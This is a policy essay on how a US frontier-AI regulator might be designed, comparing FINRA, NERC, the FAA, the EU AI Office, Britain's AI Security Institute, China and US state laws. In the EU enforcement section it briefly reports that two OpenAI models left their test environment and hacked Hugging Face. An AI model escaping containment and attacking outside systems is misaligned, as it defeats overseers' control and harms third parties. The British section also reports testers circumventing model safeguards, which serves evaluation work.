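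Some of that money pays for lobbying, including detailed comments on draft rules. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules and found that agencies tended to change their rules in the direction that businesses wanted, but not in the direction that other commenters wanted. Businesses may have supplied better information, which would make the changes easier to defend but would also mean that agencies relied on companies for their facts.

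Another route to capture is the "revolving door" between agencies and industry. Officials who hope for a job in the industry may go easy on it, and people who come from the industry may bring its views with them. The evidence is mixed. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues, 2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined firms defending companies had generally been tougher enforcers than their colleagues. A tough record may help lawyers show their skill to future employers. An agency that banned all such moves could therefore lose good staff without becoming stricter.

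Regulators can also come to share an industry's outlook without being promised money or a job. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and it happens when officials admire the people they regulate, mix with them socially and often hear their arguments. AI officials who constantly hear that delay will help China may start to see delay as a greater danger than the risks they regulate. They could be right, but they will probably hear much less from people who disagree.

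### Why formal independence isn't enough

In *Insulating Agencies* (2010), the law professor Rachel Barkow argued that lawyers had concentrated too much on whether a President could fire an agency's leaders or review its rules. Those powers affect the President's influence, but an industry can also influence an agency through the congressional committees that set its budget, through job offers and through information the industry controls. Barkow therefore looked at where an agency gets its money, whom it may hire, where its leaders may work next, whether it can do its own research, and whether others, such as state officials, can enforce the law when the agency doesn't.

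Members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission had protection from removal, but they could do little about unsafe products without staff to test them. By 2007, when companies recalled millions of toys, the commission had only about 400 staff, less than half as many as in 1980.

None of the five main designs is immune to capture. An industry that wants no new rules needs three friendly members on a commission like the FEC or the FCC, though a friendly chair may be enough. At an agency with a single head, it needs only that official. Under direct White House control, a company's chief executive can appeal straight to the President. A supervised SRO makes the industry part of the regulator, so it depends most heavily on the funding, staffing and conflict-of-interest rules that Barkow emphasised.

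### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its safety checks, because it can't employ enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft. In the 2000s it gave companies more control over this work. Boeing chose the employees who would judge, on the FAA's behalf, whether its designs met the rules. During the development of the 737 MAX, the Boeing unit that did this work had about 1,500 people, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw them.

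Boeing had added software to the MAX that pushed the nose down in certain conditions. During development the company made the software more powerful and let it act on a reading from a single sensor, but it didn't fully explain the changes to the FAA. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered the software on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

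The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency. These representatives owed a duty to the FAA, but Boeing paid them and decided their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

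The FAA also failed to use its emergency power in time. After the first crash, its staff estimated that without a fix the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and did not ground it until three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so. In 2024 the FAA grounded similar aircraft within a day of the panel blowout. An agency with a single head can act fast, but only if it understands the danger and is willing to confront the company.

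Despite the crashes, delegation can be part of a safe system. US airlines went almost 16 years without a major crash, from 2009 to 2025, under one that relied on it. The FAA's mistake was to delegate so much, with so few people to check the results, that it could miss a change to a critical system. In 2020 Congress required the agency to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and prohibited companies from interfering with those employees. It also required the agency to review the assumptions behind critical new design features before delegating checks on them.

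Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed an "FAA for AI" that could block model releases from its first day. Such an agency would need enough of its own engineers to avoid repeating the FAA's mistake.

### Pay, secrecy and access

An AI regulator will struggle to hire those engineers. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer's pay, while the main federal pay scale stops just below $200,000. Few engineers would accept the federal salary, and paying 100 of them the benchmark rate would cost $100 million a year.

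Conflict rules make hiring even harder. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that the Trump administration replaced its original choice to lead CAISI, Colin Burns, because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. A rule against hiring anyone from a frontier developer would exclude much of the available expertise. It would probably be better to hire such people but keep them out of decisions about their former employers.

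A regulator also can't test a model it doesn't have. An aircraft is hard to hide, but a developer can use a powerful model internally for months before outsiders know it exists. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain that companies decide whether to give evaluators access, and grant it under a confidentiality agreement for one release at a time. An evaluator who publishes a damaging result may worry about not being invited back. The article recommends multi-year agreements that commit developers to provide both money and access, including to internal models, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either.

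Even with full access, evaluators may have to rely on the developer to interpret the results, because the science of testing frontier models is immature. A regulator can measure a factory's emissions against a fixed limit, but it is much harder to judge how much help with a cyberattack is too much, or whether a model behaved well because it was safe or because the test was too easy.

### FINRA and the electric grid

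Supporters of a supervised SRO think it can reduce the government's disadvantage by having industry experts work on regulation. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that regulates securities brokers. Most brokerage firms must join FINRA and pay the fees that fund it. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, judges cases and punishes violations.

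FINRA explains in a notice to members that its board must authorise a proposed rule before staff file it with the SEC, the agency that supervises FINRA. The SEC then publishes the proposal for comment and decides whether to approve it. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules itself, and firms can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

FINRA's board reserves 12 seats for public governors, 10 for industry and one for the chief executive. Public governors must have no material business relationship with a broker. Three of the industry seats are reserved for small firms, one for a mid-size firm and three for large firms. This stops the biggest firms from taking every industry seat, and a similar rule would be a useful precaution for an AI body.

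Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, doubted that this arrangement was really self-regulation. In *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, she argued that FINRA answered neither to brokers, as a true industry body would, nor to the public, as a government agency must.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) does a similar job for the electric grid. Its standards were still voluntary in 2003, when a blackout hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that power companies had broken those standards, and in 2005 Congress passed a law to make such standards binding, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Industry experts draft NERC's standards and companies vote on them, but its trustees must be independent of the industry. FERC can reject a standard or order NERC to propose one,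 but it can't write the standard itself.

### The plans for an AI version

Thomas, who has worked at the White House budget office, proposed a supervised self-regulatory organization for AI in April 2026. Google published a similar plan in June. In a personal essay on 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called for the leading AI companies to fund a body whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, passing them could become a condition of selling a model in the United States. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the body could slow the industry down if necessary.

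The Treasury was working on its own version. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a body reporting to the SEC, and that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. Officials hadn't settled who would pay for it or which tests it would run. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) describes a body that would report to a Treasury official, so the Treasury may have changed its choice of supervisor by September.

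Thomas's July article specified many details that the other plans had left open. Every company with a model trained using at least 10^26 calculations (100 trillion trillion) would have to join. The supervisor would set and update this threshold, since existing members might otherwise choose one that suited them. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but couldn't vote on them.

| | FINRA | NERC | Thomas's proposal |
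|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | SEC | FERC | A new Commerce Department agency built from CAISI |
| Board | 12 public governors, 10 from industry, and the chief executive | Independent trustees and the chief executive | Two or three more independent governors than industry governors |
| Who drafts rules | FINRA's staff | Industry experts, followed by an industry vote | The body's technical staff, with engineers on loan from developers |
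| Can the supervisor write a rule itself? | Yes | No | Yes, if the body doesn't respond adequately to a request by a deadline |
| Who pays | Brokers | Electricity users, through their suppliers | Companies that supply computing power, which would pass on the cost |

Members would elect the industry governors. New independent governors would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents, and the supervisor could veto them. Separate enforcement staff would audit how companies choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Even models that a developer used only internally would have to pass safety tests. Companies could appeal to the board, then the supervisor, then a federal court, and the supervisor could take major cases directly.

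The Hassabis plan drew unusually broad support in July. Kahn reports that Elon Musk, David Sacks and OpenAI's Sam Altman all spoke well of it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio saw the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but called for a precise path to mandatory ones.

The companies then began to go ahead on their own. On 14 September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The next day, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. Digital Journal's article of the same title (2026) traces the idea to Hassabis's proposal. By late September the companies reportedly planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for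 Frontier AI*, 2026).

As of early December, Congress had not passed a law giving such a body legal powers. Without such a law, the three companies can set standards for themselves but can't make a competitor join. They could also face antitrust claims if they agreed to delay products. Thomas suggests that, for now, the President use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement that protects the companies from such claims. CAISI would approve the resulting standards, and the government would buy AI only from companies that met them. This could start quickly, but a company that didn't need government contracts could still refuse to take part.

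### Is an industry body faster?

Thomas argues that people inside the industry can write rules faster and more expertly than officials can, but the record of existing bodies is less encouraging. In June 2025, FINRA's board approved a proposal to relax limits on performance projections in brokers' communications, according to GRIP's *FINRA updates rules and rethinks oversight with broader input*. More than a year later, the SEC was still taking comments on what appears to be the same proposal, with a deadline of 28 July 2026, as FINRA told its members. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks that AI can complete would have grown about twelvefold in those 13 months.

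One example doesn't establish an average, but the legal timetable also allows long delays. The SEC normally has 45 days after publishing a FINRA proposal to decide on it, but it can extend this to as many as 240 days, or about eight months, not counting the time FINRA spends drafting. The SEC's median time for its own rules, from proposal to completion, was also eight months.

NERC can be quick or very slow. After gunmen damaged an electrical substation in California in 2013, FERC ordered NERC in March 2014 to propose a physical security standard within 90 days. NERC filed one after 77 days, and FERC approved it that November. But after freezing weather knocked out power plants in Texas and neighbouring states in February 2011, federal investigators urged better preparation for winter, and the first mandatory national standard on this took effect only in April 2023. That was two years after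 another winter storm caused huge blackouts in Texas and more than 200 people died.

FERC's order and its short deadline probably explain much of the difference. Thomas expects an industry body to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop, unless its members fear the supervisor will write the next set. An AI statute would therefore need to let the supervisor demand a rule by a fixed date. Congress could set similar deadlines for an ordinary agency, so this advantage isn't unique to an SRO.

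An industry body could save more time on technical work that isn't binding by itself than on formal rules, which would still need the supervisor's approval. For example, its staff could change a test as soon as models learned to pass it without being safe, and publish the new method for evaluators to use.

FINRA's enforcement record is open to criticism. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerage firms "restricted" but applied the label to none in the first year, although SLCG, a consulting firm that advises on securities lawsuits, thought at least 13 deserved it.

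Broader data also suggest that misconduct often goes without lasting punishment. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Egan, Matvos and Seru found in FINRA's public records that 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct between 2005 and 2015. About a third of those were repeat offenders. The study doesn't show whether a government agency would have done better. It was possible only because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary histories, and an AI body that published developers' failed tests could allow similar scrutiny even if its penalties were weak.

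### Can the industry pay without buying influence?

An industry-funded body could offer engineers competitive salaries, and it wouldn't need Congress to approve its budget every year. Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give a government agency the same freedom, but he doubts it would let civil servants earn $1 million. This freedom over pay and budgets is probably the strongest practical reason for an SRO. Higher pay could also slow the revolving door, since staff would have less to gain from moving to a developer.

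But the companies might expect something for their money. Nguyen and colleagues compare the arrangement to credit rating, in which bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares ratings from the early 1970s, when Moody's charged issuers while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings to the same bonds, but the gap disappeared after it began charging issuers too.

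How an industry pays also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment there. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

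The experiment changed several things at once, and chimney readings are easier to check than AI test results. Even so, it suggests that an industry can fund its own oversight if no company can choose or reward its assessor. Thomas's charge on computing power would help, because no single developer could threaten to stop paying. Nguyen and colleagues go further and want neutral donors or governments to pay for defining "safe", with the industry's money limited to shared testing tools. Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations.

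Accounting offers a precedent for separating standard-setters from the people who fund them. Gadinis recounts that accountants' own professional bodies set up an international standards committee in 1973. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's standards until it changed, and in 2001 it was restructured as a board whose members worked full-time, had to leave their firms and were paid through a foundation. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. But separation from the industry didn't protect the board from political pressure. During the 2008 financial crisis, the European Union pressed it into rushing through a change that let banks avoid reporting some losses.

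### Who would control the board?

Because a President can now fire the leaders of almost any federal regulator, Thomas sees a private board as the best remaining way to protect AI policy from sudden political change. Only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. A President would find it harder to install loyalists there than at a commission.

Thomas's design would protect the body better against a takeover than against obstruction, because the President would still control the supervisor that approves its rules and budget. An administration that opposed AI regulation could reject every new rule, approve too little money and veto independent governors it disliked. Thomas would limit these powers by requiring public reasons and court review, and by setting minimum funding in the statute.

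A public majority on the board may not last either. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police Nasdaq properly and had let dealers influence its regulatory work. The SEC ordered changes that included strong public representation, and by 1997 people from outside the industry held a majority of the board. On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to reverse that balance, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). Under the proposal, industry governors would outnumber public governors by one or two, and public governors would hold between 41.7% and 47.4% of the two groups' combined seats.

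FINRA argues that the original conflict disappeared when its predecessor sold Nasdaq, and that professional staff, independent hearings and SEC oversight would still guard against undue influence. These points are reasonable, but brokers would gain control of a body that can punish them. If Congress wants the board of an AI body to keep its independent majority, it should put the requirement in the statute so that the body and its supervisor can't change it on their own.

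A majority of "public" governors also achieves little if those governors think like the industry. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, objects in its *FINRA Governance Review* that many public governors have had long careers in finance. Nguyen and colleagues call a gradual shift in governors' interests "composition drift". The same problem could easily arise in AI, where a researcher with no current employer might still own shares in one developer or hope to work for another. An AI statute could ban such investments and impose a waiting period before governors take industry jobs.

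The supervising agency's membership matters too. The SEC, which will decide on FINRA's request, has no members from the opposition party. *Commission Quorum Requirement*, an SEC rule change from September 2026, allows a single member to decide a matter when all the others in office are disqualified. This lets the commission keep making decisions but leaves fewer people to question a private body's plans.

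### How much power can a private body have?

Under the Constitution's private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let private bodies help to regulate only if a government agency keeps authority over them. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set binding wages and hours for their competitors. In 1940 the Court upheld another coal law, under which industry boards proposed prices and a federal commission set them.

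The Court applied similar reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). It allowed a private company to help manage a fund for telephone and internet service because the FCC retained control. An AI body would have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge if it only proposed rules to a federal supervisor, but a power to punish companies would be more vulnerable.

In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write safety and anti-doping rules for horse racing under FTC oversight. A federal appeals court struck the arrangement down in November 2022 because the FTC couldn't change the authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks. The same court then accepted the authority's rulemaking but objected to its enforcement powers, while other appeals courts upheld both. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider the disputes in light of *Consumers'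 Research*.

FINRA has also run into trouble over enforcement. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, discussed in a Cato Institute article, the federal appeals court in Washington found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. Expulsion usually puts a broker out of business. An AI body that blocked a model from the market could do comparable damage, so a court would probably want a federal agency to review that decision first. Waiting for that review would remove much of the body's speed advantage in an emergency.

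A court might also decide that a private board with such power is part of the government. Congress described the audit board in *Free Enterprise Fund* as a private corporation, but both sides accepted that the Constitution applied to it as a government body. If a court treated an AI board the same way, the President could probably remove its members, and the board would lose the independence that Thomas values.

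Cato's article argues that supervised industry bodies tend to become more governmental over time. In the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas expected stock exchanges to take the lead while the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". In 1975, after self-regulation proved inadequate in several areas, Congress gave the SEC much more power over exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions. The added supervision made the system more accountable but brought approvals and appeals that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, draws a similar lesson from finance and would give industry bodies only a narrow role.

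### Secrets and public trust

FINRA mostly handles financial records, but an AI body would hold details of dangerous capabilities and have early access to every major developer's models, making it an attractive target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues recommend separating public ratings from confidential findings for developers and from classified details before the first tests begin. Otherwise, intelligence agencies may gradually classify more of the work, and the public would have to trust an industry-funded body whose evidence it can't see.

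Foreign governments may trust it even less. British or Japanese officials have little reason to accept a safety certificate from a body that American companies pay for and that gives foreign governments no role. Nguyen and colleagues want to reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. They also want the body to examine harms to privacy and other rights, because people may doubt its good faith if it tests only for dangers that worry companies and security agencies. The wider mandate might win support, but it would give a new organisation more work before it had mastered the urgent tests.

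Cato's article proposes dividing the work among several private evaluators. One might test for cyber risks under the federal cybersecurity agency and another for biological risks under the health department. CAISI would set minimum standards for both. Federal agencies would make or promptly review any decision to keep a model off the market. Competition could expose a lax evaluator, but developers might also shop around for one. A general-purpose model would need to satisfy several evaluators, so Congress would have to decide who resolves conflicting results.

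Under either arrangement, the government would still need its own experts. A supervisor that can't repeat the most important tests has to accept the private body's word, much as the FAA accepted Boeing's. Even a small federal team could recheck a random sample of results, as the researchers did in Gujarat, but it would need guaranteed access to the models and enough money to pay people who understand them.

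## What do Europe, Britain, China and the US states show?

Several governments already have a body that deals with frontier AI, so Congress can learn from these bodies as well as from the regulation of elections, telephones and aircraft. The same questions apply to each body: who makes its decisions, who can overrule them, how long its rules took, and whether those rules have changed since.

### A regulator inside the European Commission

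The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful. It also regulates "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control part of a medical device. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the model rules through its AI Office, while national authorities enforce the rules for most high-risk systems.

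The AI Office is part of the Commission department for digital policy, not a separate agency, and follows that department's annual management plan, according to Hunton's *European Commission to Establish AI Office*. Any mention of the AI Office in the law means the Commission, under the definition that accompanies the EU AI Act's *Article 75*. The 27 commissioners therefore formally make the decisions, though they can delegate routine matters.

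Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, compare this arrangement with an agency over which the Commission would have less day-to-day control, and prefer a mixture of the two. Among US designs, the AI Office most resembles direct White House control, because the officials who run it also make industrial and trade policy. But it works under a detailed statute, the EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from national governments, and the European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote.

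*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the Commission's powers over models escalate. The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before ordering any of these measures, it may negotiate with the developer, and it can make the developer's promises legally binding. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

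The US government lacked this range of remedies when it dealt with Fable 5 in June 2026. The EU also has stronger safeguards for developers. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to tell a developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the EU AI Act, and it can cancel or change a fine.

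The Commission can also update parts of the law without new legislation. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Novelli and colleagues already considered this threshold outdated in 2024 because smaller models were becoming more capable. The Commission may change it by a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states in the Council object. Developers can contest their own models' classification. A US statute could copy this arrangement only in part, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an agency's action without passing a bill and sending it to the President.

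### The first months of enforcement

The model rules applied from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. In between, the Commission says, the AI Office held technical discussions with developers about how they assessed and reduced risks. Most leading Western developers, though not Meta, signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. The Commission has told companies that haven't signed to expect more requests for information, which gives them a reason to follow the code.

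Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said publicly that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had never before raised a recall over specific incidents.

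A power to recall models does little good if the regulator hears of a problem at the same time as the public, as one of those incidents showed. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

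The office is also understaffed. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 across the two units that do most of the work on the Act, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

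Politics may limit enforcement as much as staffing does. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, quotes Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, who fears that the US government will treat action against American developers as an attack on US commercial interests. The officials who would order a recall work for the European Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States. A separate agency might find it easier to ignore tariff threats, though it would still depend on the Commission and member states for money.

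### How Europe postponed its own rules

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal dealt with uses of AI, and legislators added rules for the underlying models during the negotiations. Enforcement of the model rules began 63 months after the proposal. At METR's older rate, the length of tasks that AI can complete would have doubled nine times in that period, a 512-fold increase.

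The high-risk rules will take longer still. Most were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. Neither the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply nor many of the national authorities were ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore set new dates:

| Duties | Original date | Current date |
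|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models: duties apply | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models: Commission can enforce | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission originally wanted the high-risk duties to start once standards were available, and by the dates in the table at the latest. The European Parliament preferred fixed dates and got them. Tying the start date to standards means companies don't have to comply before standards exist to show them how, but it rewards slow work on the standards. Fixed dates are easier to plan around, although legislators have now shown that they are willing to change them.

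The amendment took about eight months from proposal to law and came into force six days before the deadline it postponed. EU legislators can evidently act fairly fast when a deadline is close. But companies that had spent money preparing for the August 2026 deadline gained nothing from being early. The amendment also bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, starting in December 2026.

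Several groups on the right and in the centre of the Parliament thought the changes didn't simplify enough, while the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

The delay doesn't show that a different kind of regulator would have been faster. The dates did not change for the model rules, which one central body enforces. The high-risk rules depended on private standards organisations and 27 governments, any of which could delay the rest.

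### Poland, Spain and Ireland

Each EU member state had until 2 August 2025 to choose its national authorities. *Building a centralised national AI authority* (Króliński, 2026) found that only nine of the 27 had officially done so by early 2026. Another ten had published proposals. Of those 19 countries, 17 divided the work among existing regulators, from two bodies in Germany to 14 in France.

Poland plans to give the whole job to a new commission. Its members would include representatives of the competition, finance, broadcasting and telecoms regulators. The digital ministry argued that Poland has too few AI specialists to spread across many agencies, which would compete to hire them. Under the draft law of February 2026, a company could ask the commission for a binding opinion on how the Act applies to its product.

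The digital ministry first proposed an independent office with 100 staff and 448 million złoty (about €105 million) over ten years. After the finance ministry objected to the cost, the February draft cut the budget to 278 million złoty and the staff to 70. It also moved the staff into the digital ministry, whose director general would control hiring. The commissioners would keep their legal independence but rely on the ministry's employees, much as the members of a US commission rely on staff who answer to the chair.

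Spain moved first, creating a dedicated agency in 2023, before the AI Act had passed. The agency, attached to the digital ministry, had about 30 staff in mid-2025. Although it had a dedicated agency, Spain decided to share enforcement among seven bodies, including the central bank and the data protection authority.

In September 2025, Ireland named 13 existing regulators to enforce the Act and announced a National AI Office, planned for August 2026, to coordinate them. The office would provide technical expertise to the regulators and deal with Brussels, but would have no power to enforce the Act itself. This arrangement keeps people who understand banks or medical devices in charge of AI in those fields, but the office can't make a reluctant regulator act.

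Financial supervision offers some evidence on the choice. Króliński cites research on Norway, which tried using the same examiners for banks and insurers and found that the loss of specialist knowledge outweighed the gain in consistency. This is less of a problem for a frontier AI regulator, which examines a few similar models instead of thousands of different uses. Poland's argument about scarce experts seems stronger for that job, and the EU itself put model supervision in one place. However, *Which Governance for AI?* (Bassini, 2023) points out that a new AI authority can clash with existing regulators, such as those for data protection, unless the law clearly divides their responsibilities.

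### Britain's testers have access but no powers

Britain's AI Security Institute has more technical expertise than the EU's AI Office but less legal power. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the department for science and technology. It has more than 100 technical staff, many from leading AI companies and universities, and it tests models for dangers such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But it can't make developers give it access to a model, order them to fix one or fine them.

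The institute's access to models depends on companies' consent. At a summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. Politico reported the following April that most had not yet done so. Later in 2024, the institute and its American counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Access had improved, but developers still chose what to share and when.

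The institute's testing has produced information that a rule-maker would need. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said its testers had found ways round the safeguards of every system they examined. It also found that safeguards were improving. The expert time needed to find a general way round them rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A rule requiring "state of the art" safeguards would have little meaning unless somebody could take such measurements.

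Companies may share more with testers who can't punish them, but if a developer ignores a serious finding, the institute can do little more than tell ministers. No statute protects the institute either, so the government needed no vote in Parliament in February 2025 to rename it and announce that it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech.

The British government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models, but it had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. Existing regulators continued to apply their own laws to AI in fields such as data protection and broadcasting. Britain shows that a government can build technical expertise without first creating a regulator. CAISI plays a similar role in the United States and likewise depends on goodwill.

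### China's three-month rule

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It published the final text with six other government bodies on 13 July, 93 days after the draft. The measures came into force on 15 August and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China.

The comment period changed the measures. Chinese academics and companies had criticised the draft as unworkable. It would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data. Under the final measures, they must take effective steps to improve the data's quality. Officials also dropped a requirement to retrain a model within three months of finding that it produced banned content, and exempted research and products that companies don't offer to the public.

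China moved quickly partly because it already had laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and the CAC had recently written rules for recommendation algorithms and for synthetic images and audio. Those rules had created a system for registering algorithms and assessing their security, which the new measures extended to chatbots. The CAC also left detail for later, and in February 2024 a standards committee published technical requirements, including a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.

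The rest came from the absence of checks that slow Western regulators. The CAC is also an office of the Communist Party, so the regulator and the political leadership are largely the same people. It didn't have to publish an answer to each important comment, and outsiders can't tell whose arguments persuaded it. Chinese courts can hear complaints about particular official decisions but can't strike down a ministry's rules, so a company with a good legal argument could not have stopped the CAC, though senior leaders could have overruled it.

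These missing checks matter more because the measures control speech as well as safety. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power. Services able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment, which in practice works as a licence. Baidu unveiled its chatbot in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until 31 August. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services.

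China has since added rules on labelling AI-generated content, which the CAC proposed in September 2024 and issued six months later, in March 2025. A democratic government could copy the short comment period, the reuse of existing registration systems and the practice of leaving tests to technical documents. But it should also publish its reasons and allow court review, which the Chinese approach lacks, because these protect people from a regulator that is wrong or abuses its power.

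### Attorneys general and emergency offices

American states have regulated frontier AI mostly without creating new regulators. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes large developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, and a court decides whether to impose them.

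California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports. It can adopt a rule accepting a federal reporting system in place of the state's if the federal standard is at least as strict, but it has no general power to add duties. From 2027, another department must review the law's definitions every year, including which models and developers the law covers, but that department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

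California had considered a stronger regulator in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have set up a Board of Frontier Models and let a state agency update which models the law covered. SB 53 gives no agency that power, so its threshold of 10^26 training calculations applies until legislators change it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The attorney general will enforce it. Unlike California, New York is also setting up an office for frontier AI, in its Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules to carry out the act and will report on developers each year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and they have since reduced the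 maximum fines.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to have annual independent audits. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any state. Private auditors will therefore do much of the checking, and the experiment in Gujarat suggests that who chooses and pays them will matter.

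Voters in California and New York elect their attorneys general separately from their governors, who can't dismiss them. After *Slaughter*, this makes the attorneys general more independent of the governor than almost any federal regulator is of the president. But attorneys general still have political ambitions, and their lawyers need outside help to judge whether a model is dangerous. Lawsuits are also a slow way to deal with a risk that is already spreading. These laws will probably do more to reveal problems than to stop them.

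### How far can anyone compare them?

| Body | Who decides | Who can overrule it | From first draft to rules in force | Changes since |
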